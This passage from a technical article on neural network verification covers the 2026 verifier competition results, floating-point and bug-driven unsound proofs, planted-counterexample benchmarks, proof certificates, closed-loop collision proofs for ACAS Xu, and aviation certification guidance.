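| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | Linear bounds, branch and bound |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | Star sets, zonotopes, boxes |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | PGD, linear bounds without splitting |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | Bounds, branch and bound |
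| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | Star sets, zonotopes |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | Sampling and local search |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | PGD, intervals, input splitting |

The top four tools all use GPUs and split queries into cases, but they calculate bounds in different ways. Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bounds combined with branch and bound on GPUs still work best. PyRAT's third place shows that zonotopes can also do well.

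Tools that handle many kinds of network have an advantage in the ranking, because a tool received no points for benchmarks it didn't enter. Some tools also lost many points for wrong answers. Bright entered only 11 benchmarks and averaged about 91 points on them, so its seventh place reflects the range of networks it supports more than its performance on them. α,β-CROWN also won the smaller extended track, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574 and PyRAT's 478.

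Wehbe and Bak spent only two months on Vibecheck, but it came close to α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. They mostly used the model Claude Opus 4.8 to write the code. Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong answers.

Vibecheck combines most of the methods in this section, including optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Its creators describe only its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result therefore shows that an AI coding assistant can help experts quickly combine known methods into a very competitive verifier. It doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, since Bak had already developed nnenum and VNN-COMP lists him as a general chair.

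Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, which came eleventh. Comparing the two results is not a fair test of AI-written code against human-written code, because nnenum ran without a GPU, was entered in about half as many benchmarks and lost points for wrong answers.

### Networks trained to be easier to verify

Developers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the network learns weights that give the right answer and keep those bounds tight. But some networks trained this way remain hard to verify.

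Konstantin Kaulen created a benchmark from six image classifiers trained in this way. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 robustness queries, 2,994 timed out. He then chose 60 instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
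| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |

The best result, 63.3%, partly reflects how Kaulen chose the instances. In his earlier test, α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of all the queries, but only 42 of the 60 chosen for the benchmark. It settled 38 of the 60 in the competition, where the average time limit was six minutes. The benchmark therefore measures how tools perform on difficult cases, and its results don't apply to certified training in general.

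SuperSimple found as many violations as the best tools but completed no proofs. Every instance compares the correct label's score with every other score, so one unproved comparison leaves the instance unsettled.

Timeouts also make it harder to compare the networks themselves. Two of the classifiers sort small colour pictures into ten classes, and their input region allows each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its full range. Kaulen proved that the standard network was correct and robust on 66.04% of the test images, and a wider version on 60.28%. But 6.58% of the queries timed out on the standard network and 14.33% on the wider one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would be ahead.

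## When can a "verified" answer be wrong?

A verifier can report UNSAT even though the network in use breaks the property. This can happen because most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them, or because the verifier has a bug. When an output is very close to a limit, two tools can also give opposite answers without a bug in either, depending on how they round and how much error the rules allow.

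### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Computers often run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432, for example, this format can store only even whole numbers.

Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1.5 and computes

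h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier can prove that y is at most 1.5. But at x = 1.5 the first sum is 16,777,217.5, which the computer rounds to 16,777,218, so the output is 2. The verifier may miss this error. Because the ReLU is always active, many tools would merge the two layers into y = x, which requires no rounding.

The huge constant makes the error easy to see. For a value between 1 and 2, rounding changes a single result by at most 0.00000006. Errors can build up over many layers, but in most networks they matter only when an output is very close to its limit. The small network from earlier sections reaches y1 = 1 at x = 1, so there is no margin for rounding if the limit is 1, but plenty if it is 1.5.

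Verifiers also round their own calculations. Reluplex used 64-bit numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 simplex steps, it measured how far its current values had drifted from the original equations. If the total error was above 0.000001, it rebuilt its working equations from the originals. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. According to the Reluplex paper, these safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. Reluplex's ACAS Xu results are therefore strong evidence, but not strict proofs.

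### Searching for rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find such errors deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove that image classifiers were robust. They then looked for images that broke the proofs:

1. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would have made the proof fail.
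2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed image on which the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They changed this image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time and kept the changes that reduced the lead, until the label changed.

The team tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour pictures. They ran each classifier with five implementations of its convolution layers, which slide a small filter across the image. All five compute the same function in exact arithmetic but round differently. In 82 of the 320 cases, the search found an image that changed the classifier's label, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. One implementation, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

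These figures show that a complete verifier's answer can fail on real software. But the researchers adjusted each picture until the proof had almost no margin, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. The same approach would work on a box-like property if an attacker could choose an input region where the output is just below its limit.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, the incomplete method that α,β-CROWN builds on. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove a property with such a small margin, which happened to protect it from this attack.

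CROWN could still give a wrong answer for a network designed to cause one. In exact arithmetic, the network's last ReLU received a sum that never rose above zero, so its output was always zero. The network compared this output with a second score fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the second score was always higher, but rounding errors pushed the first one above it in all five implementations. An attacker could also multiply both scores by ten million to make the difference look normal. A small safety margin is therefore a reasonable precaution for a network you trained yourself, but not for one from somebody who may want to deceive you.

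### The order of addition

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that all the leading verifiers they know of fail to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the network's exact output despite the verifier's own rounding, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain the output that the deployed network actually computes, which may vary between runs. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested.

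A simple sum shows how a network could do this. Suppose one node calculates

d = 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

If the computer adds from left to right, d is 2. If it starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones separately, each addition rounds back to 16,777,216, and d is 0. A second node, s = ReLU(1 − d), is 0 with the first order and 1 with the second. An attacker could use a large weight to connect s to an output. A verifier that adds from left to right would prove that s is always 0, but s would be 1 on a computer that uses the other order.

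A network is very unlikely to learn such a switch by accident. The attack matters most when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier. Researchers are still studying the more ordinary problem of floating-point error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers guarantees based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

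### Planted counterexamples

A bug in the verifier can make a proof wrong even in exact arithmetic. Such a bug can be hard to notice, because if one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a complicated type of image network. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

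SoundnessBench, the collection of classifiers with planted counterexamples, can expose such bugs. If a verifier proves robustness in a region that contains a planted counterexample, the proof must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues hid the counterexamples in several ways:

- They changed every input number by 98% to 100% of the allowed amount, which put each counterexample near a corner of the input box.
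- They stopped training a wrong label to win once its lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find.
- They trained each classifier to resist the last 300 attacks on each example, because resisting only the newest one could undo its resistance to earlier ones. In a test on four classifiers without this memory, no counterexample stayed hidden.
- They mixed in examples without planted counterexamples, so developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

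Three of the verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh, a smooth activation function | 10 of 18 |
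| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug. An average pooling layer replaces a small window of values with their average, then moves the window along. Both tools calculated bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moved by exactly its own width. In networks where it didn't, the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug using the planted counterexamples. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence when they share code. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it used the solver Gurobi, but didn't find the exact cause.

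No tool gave a false proof on the ReLU networks without pooling, which are the closest to the ACAS Xu networks. This is reassuring, but the test can miss smaller bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the bounds were 26% to 50% narrower, so a bug that made all the bounds 10% too narrow would have gone unnoticed.

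VNN-COMP 2026 included a newer version of the benchmark, with 60 properties of two networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of them and Vibecheck to 39, so the best tools can now find many of the hidden counterexamples. Five tools each proved 14 properties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, although its team had proposed the benchmark.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

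Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results in the main track, including missing counterexamples, where a tool reports a violation without providing a valid input to support it.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmark with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7) |
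| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and he has since fixed it. This fits the results, because the organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. SobolBox's UNSAT answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. The other teams don't explain their errors in their descriptions.

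A false proof is far more dangerous than an invalid counterexample, which at worst sends an engineer looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The totals don't separate the two kinds of error, but the ACAS Xu results give some clues. ACT received three penalties there but found 46 of the 47 violations, so at least two of the penalties were for properties that hold, and those can't have been false proofs. nnenum correctly proved all 139 true properties, so its one penalty was for a false property and may have been for a false proof.

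Some wrong answers may be missing from the table. In the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123, and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but we can't confirm this from the scores. Marabou's results looked much the same in 2023.

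### Disagreements at the boundary

In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the query's conditions by a small tolerance. The organisers allowed this because tools round differently. But relaxing a limit changes the question. The small network satisfies y1 ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1], so the query is UNSAT. If the rules also allow x = 1.00005, then y1 = 1.00005 and the query becomes SAT. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed one.

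In 2026, the organisers required every submitted input to satisfy the input limits exactly. They ran the network on each input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, then checked the output. If the output met the query's conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid and showed that any tool answering UNSAT was wrong. If the output missed them by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but its answer didn't count against other tools.

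| Requirement | Submitted x | y1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 ≤ 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Valid, and refutes an UNSAT answer |
| y1 ≤ 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | Full points, but refutes nothing |
| y1 ≤ 1 | 1.00005 | 1.00005 | Rejected |

The second row shows that two contradictory answers can both earn points. This is a sensible way to score tools that round differently, but a user should check whether a reported violation is exact. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't settle every case, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, so an input very close to the boundary may be a counterexample on one computer but not on another.

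### Making the arithmetic safe

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding outwards, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up. For example, if an upper bound comes to 1.00000003, the nearest 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1 and about 1.00000012. Ordinary rounding would give 1, which is too low, so the verifier uses the larger number. The bounds become slightly looser but still contain the exact result.

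PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic. They made this claim without restriction in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the tool ran on a machine without a GPU that year. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, but PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all its 2026 results.

Outward rounding doesn't account for differences in the order of addition. In the earlier sum for d, adding from left to right involves no rounding, so the verifier's bounds would be exactly [2, 2], but a computer that adds in the other order would still get 0. Jia and Rinard therefore want sound verifiers to specify which implementations their proofs cover. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the number type in a query, but that alone doesn't fix the order of the calculations. Roy and colleagues say people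 should also record the ONNX version used in each verification.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't be enough either, because the deployed network would still round. The network could instead be designed so that rounding errors can be removed. If every weight and every node's value is a multiple of 0.01, their products, and the sums of those products, are multiples of 0.0001. As long as the computer's total error is less than 0.00005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 gives the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. Jia and Rinard consider this a way to get sound and complete verification, but note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

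### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is evidence for an UNSAT answer that a separate, simpler program can check without repeating the search.

For the small network, we can certify that y1 never exceeds 1.5. The certificate uses these lines, of which the first two are the upper lines for the ReLUs:

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2

y1 = h1 + h2

y1 > 1.5

As before, the first two add up to h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which contradicts the last two. The certificate only has to list how many times to use each line (its multiplier), which is once here. The checker confirms that the two upper lines are valid for x in [−1, 1], adds everything up and finds the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

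If the verifier split the query into cases, the certificate needs a contradiction for each case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover every possibility. This can make certificates very large. Reluplex's property 1 proofs took over 1.5 million splits, and that many two-way splits produce at least as many cases. If each case needed one multiplier for each of an ACAS Xu network's 305 hidden and output nodes, the certificates would contain more than 450 million numbers in total. A verifier with tighter bounds needs fewer splits, so its certificates could be much smaller.

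The competition does not yet require certificates for UNSAT answers. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal and point to growing research on proof generation by the teams of Omri Isac, Hai Duong and Yizhak Elboher. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers depend on a specific base verifier, so they can't be used to check most other tools.

Checking a certificate would reveal whether the verifier skipped a case or miscalculated a bound, but it might not reveal an error in reading the network file. If the checker and verifier used the same faulty description of a pooling layer, the checker would accept a correct proof about the wrong network. The checker should therefore read the original file with its own code, and use exact fractions so that rounding can't hide a mistake. Even then, the certificate covers only the network as computed in exact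 arithmetic, so the first example in this section could have a valid certificate for y ≤ 1.5 and still output 2.

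## Does a proved output property make the aircraft safe?

A proved output property covers one decision by one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions, how both aircraft move, how quickly the pilot responds and how accurate the sensors are. An aircraft could therefore collide with another even if all ten ACAS Xu properties hold. Ruling out a collision requires a proof about the closed loop, which is the network together with the aircraft it controls.

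Property 3, for example, requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property holds whether the turn is left or right. It also holds if the aircraft turns too slowly to escape, or if the network advises the opposite turn a second later. Bak and Tran point out that most verification research on these networks has concerned properties of this kind, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions.

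### Following the aircraft step by step

Closed-loop verification usually works forward in time:

1. Start with a box of possible states, such as positions and speeds.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output for that box.
3. Calculate every state that the aircraft could reach before the next decision.
4. Put a box around those states and go back to step 2.

If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. Step 2 is the same problem as finding limits for a box-like output property, but the verifier has to solve it again for every decision, and errors can build up.

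The small network shows how. Suppose x is a drone's distance in metres from its planned path, with negative values on the left. The network's second output, y2, equals x, and once a second the autopilot corrects half of that distance:

new x = x − y2/2

The distance therefore halves every second. If x starts in [−1, 1], it is in [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and in [−0.25, 0.25] after two.

An analysis that uses only boxes loses the connection between the output and the state. At the start, x and y2 both lie in [−1, 1], and these limits are exact. The highest new x appears to be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but this combines x = 1 with y2 = −1, a correction in the wrong direction that the network never makes. The lowest appears to be −1.5 for the same reason. The second step starts from [−1.5, 1.5] and gives [−2.25, 2.25]. The calculated range grows by half at every step, although the real one shrinks by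 half. Tighter output limits can't fix this, since the limits at the start were already exact.

Splitting restores some of it. If we cut [−1, 1] into 20 pieces of width 0.1, then in the piece [0.9, 1] the output is also in [0.9, 1], and the new x lies between 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Together, the pieces give [−0.55, 0.55]. Cutting that range into 11 pieces and repeating the calculation gives [−0.325, 0.325].

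A richer description can do better without any splitting. With a slope of 1 for the lower line of each ReLU, linear bound propagation gives

1.5x − 0.5 ≤ y2 ≤ 1.5x + 0.5

Substituting these formulas into the equation for the new x shows that it lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. The new x is therefore in [−0.5, 0.5], which is its exact range.

| Method | Range after one step | Range after two steps |
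|---|---|---|
| One box | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| Boxes 0.1 wide | [−0.55, 0.55] | [−0.325, 0.325] |
| Linear formulas, slope 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| True range | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] |

A slope of 1 gave a poor lower limit on y2 itself, −2 instead of −1, but it is the best choice here because the drone's next position is what matters. A tool that finds the tightest box around the output before considering the drone would choose the wrong slope.

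### Proving that a collision can't happen

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the forward method to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. The unsafe states are near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically.

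One method divides the possible states into small cells and uses the verifier ReluVal to find every piece of advice that a network could give somewhere in each cell. It then assumes that the network could give any of that advice anywhere in the cell. It moves the cell forward one second under each piece of advice, marks every cell that the result overlaps, and repeats. If the set of marked cells stops changing and includes no near-collision, the aircraft stay safe from then on.

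| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |

For VerticalCAS, the calculation keeps more than a box after each step. Let h be the intruder's height relative to our aircraft, v our climb rate and a our acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

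h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a

so 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v, whatever the acceleration. Suppose h is 200 feet, v is zero and a is between 10 and 14 feet per second squared. Then h′ is between 193 and 195, v′ is between 10 and 14, and 2h′ + v′ is always 400. The box around these values also contains h′ = 195 with v′ = 14, where the total is 404. The extra equation rules that point out.

Both systems turned out to be safe if pilots follow the advice almost perfectly. The conditions matter a great deal, though:

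- **Pilot response.** With the expected accelerations, VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically at the moment they lose horizontal separation. If the acceleration can differ by 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed gap falls to 101 feet. At 6 it is 12 feet, and the proof fails.
- **Pilot delay.** With a three-second delay, near-collisions become reachable in VerticalCAS because the network keeps reversing its advice while the pilot is still following the old advice. Preventing more than one reversal removes them.
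- **Turn rates.** The first HorizontalCAS networks guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only with exact turn rates. Networks retrained to give alerts more readily could tolerate differences of 0.2 degrees per second.
- **Speed.** The HorizontalCAS proof assumes that our aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Initial attempts with equal speeds failed.
- **Sensor error.** When position estimates could be wrong by 5% of the distance, ReluVal took about 100 times longer and the proof failed. In many cells the network could advise both a strong left and a strong right turn.

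The proof here can fail even when a collision is impossible or very unlikely. The method includes movements that can't happen, as in the drone example, so a cell marked as a collision may be unreachable. It also counts any possible collision as a failure, however unlikely, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume a narrower range of pilot responses than the one used to design the systems. For networks based on VerticalCAS, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead assigns probabilities to the aircraft's possible movements and gives probabilistic guarantees.

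### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the original 45 ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions at all the speeds they were designed for. To make collisions as easy to avoid as they could, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the networks follows all advice immediately and exactly. Under these assumptions, a collision can't result from a bad sensor or a slow pilot.

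Their method has two main ideas. One is to round the aircraft's state before giving it to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on each of them, without a verifier such as Reluplex. The other is to start from the collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets. The first attempt had 1,267,200.
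2. For each set and each possible piece of advice, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones where they really give that advice.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If every set runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. If one reaches the starting distance, that system has a path to a collision. The researchers then replay the path on the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they halve one of the rounding steps and try again.

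The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, our aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but our aircraft can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve that. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind, and our aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks turn it back in, causing a collision that wouldn't have happened without the system.

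A third collision happens after 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind our aircraft, and the angle for its direction jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A local robustness proof with a small ε wouldn't reveal this, because the small region of inputs it covers wouldn't include both ends.

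The researchers could prove safety only in a narrower case. With our aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof applies to the networks with rounding added, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks for collisions only once a second. When the researchers lowered our aircraft's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

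Random simulation would probably have missed that one. The team ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier safety evaluation. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, there were about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters, and our aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those. Most of the collisions at the same height involved a slow aircraft of ours and a fast intruder. The paper's text mistakenly reverses the two, but the averages it reports are 133 feet per second for our aircraft and 998 for the intruder.

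### Keeping part of the lookup table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) instead treat the lookup table as the specification and require the networks to agree with it. Where they can't prove agreement, the aircraft uses the table.

They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, assuming a fixed speed for each aircraft and the same height for both. A box passes if the network can give only advice that the table also gives there. A fast incomplete verifier, DeepPoly, settled most of the boxes, and two complete ones, Reluplex and Planet, worked on the rest. The boxes that failed go into a "safety net", which stores the table's advice for them. In flight, a small program first checks whether the current situation is in the safety net, and runs the network only if it isn't.

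The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, so the safety net needs much less memory than the networks. But this design guarantees only that the hybrid system agrees with the table, so if the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the hybrid system does too.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built open-source safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored all the entries it got wrong.

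| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and they return advice in under 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation. A real ACAS X would need more memory, since these simplified versions cover only part of its range. For example, both aircraft in HorizontalCAS always fly at 200 feet per second.

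The 100% agreement applies only to the points in the table. Between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between neighbouring entries. Damour's boxes also cover the points in between. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump between −180 and 180 degrees makes HorizontalCAS harder to learn, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine. That would remove the jump, which Bak and Tran suspect caused their 159-second collision.

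### Neural controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly event that compares closed-loop verifiers without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers, including a car's cruise control, a quadrotor and VerticalCAS. Many of the requirements are boxes around the system's state instead of the network's output. In one benchmark, a cart with a rotating arm, all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

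| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CROWN-Reach builds on the methods of α,β-CROWN. The figures for immrax are less certain, because the report's table lists a violation on a benchmark that the text describes as verified. The tool also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so it sometimes solves a different problem from the other tools.

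In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below our aircraft, which is descending. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools analyzed two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle allowed acceleration and one who always chooses the worst.

| Descent rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
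| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases and took less than 0.4 seconds on each. But the violations in the last two rows don't show that the networks gave bad advice. The strongest climb in the benchmark has an acceleration of about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft descends at 25.5 feet per second and starts that climb at once from a gap of 129 feet, the gap after two seconds is

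129 − 25.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10.7 × 2² = 99.4 feet

No advice could have met the requirement from there. The violations also aren't near-collisions, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and the test ends after 10 seconds.

The calculated sets can also grow quickly in other benchmarks. In a spacecraft docking task, simulations look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". No tool solved the task. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA needed 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box 100 times narrower in each of six directions. On a cart that balances a pole, where the controller acts 50 times a second, CORA also had to shrink the starting box.

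On one benchmark, in which a robot steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The controllers have at most a thousand nodes, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP, where tools check networks without the systems they control. The list of solved and unsolved instances hardly changed from 2025.

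### Are single-decision properties worth proving?

Critics say the ten properties miss the actual hazard. Julian and Kochenderfer call them "only sanity checks", which ought to hold but don't guarantee safety over time. Kochenderfer was himself one of the researchers behind Reluplex. Damour and colleagues don't think the properties are enough for certification, partly because nobody has linked them to the official standard for ACAS Xu.

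Even a real violation may not matter much. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes a search for small input changes that alter the advice of one ACAS Xu network. Experts on the system judged that the examples the search found were border cases or short-range cases and weren't important enough to worry about.

Defenders of these checks can point to real faults they have found, such as the violation of property 8. Katz and colleagues also argue that certification depends on proving that certain inputs can't produce a wrong alert.

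Researchers can also derive the output property from how aircraft move. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each piece of advice is safe, then used Reluplex to look for advice given outside its safe region. They found thousands of counterexamples. Each is still a single decision, but it is much more clearly connected to a collision than a score above 1,500 is.

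The critics are right that the ten properties don't ensure the aircraft is safe. The networks pass most of those checks, yet Bak and Tran still found collisions with other aircraft. This is more an argument against the choice of properties than against proving output properties. The HorizontalCAS proof consists largely of 14.8 billion small checks on network outputs, and Damour's safety net depends on similar checks in 304,000 boxes.

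Guidance for safety engineers gives such proofs a limited role. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a proof about ACAS Xu networks as an example of verification evidence, but also requires developers to show that the formal model is valid, including its assumptions about the surroundings. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists verifiability as one of seven main challenges for certification. The others include data quality, robustness and the difficulty of specifying what the system should do.

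*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses ACAS Xu as an example to show where a proof would fit. It builds an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. The assurance case for Damour's hybrid system has about 120 elements, and the formal proof of agreement with the table supports only some of them.

### What aviation bodies accept in late 2026

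No aviation body yet treats a proved output property as sufficient on its own, and the main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is unfinished. The 2023 ForMuLA report from EASA and Collins Aerospace was research and set no rules.

EASA gives its most detailed published guidance in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, dated April 2024. It covers AI that enhances human abilities (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with people (Level 2). Christensen and colleagues explain three of its objectives that matter for formal proofs:

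- **LM-04** asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. Statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks.
- **LM-10** asks developers to verify the trained network against its requirements.
- **IMP-11** asks for the same check on the version that runs in the aircraft, where rounding may change the results.

They argue that a safety net meets all three, because it has been compared with the table at every point. This is their reading of the guidance, and EASA hasn't certified such a system. EASA has since proposed an Issue 3, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. The proposal was still open for consultation when they wrote their paper in August 2026.

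EASA also managed a two-year research project called MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet the objectives. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

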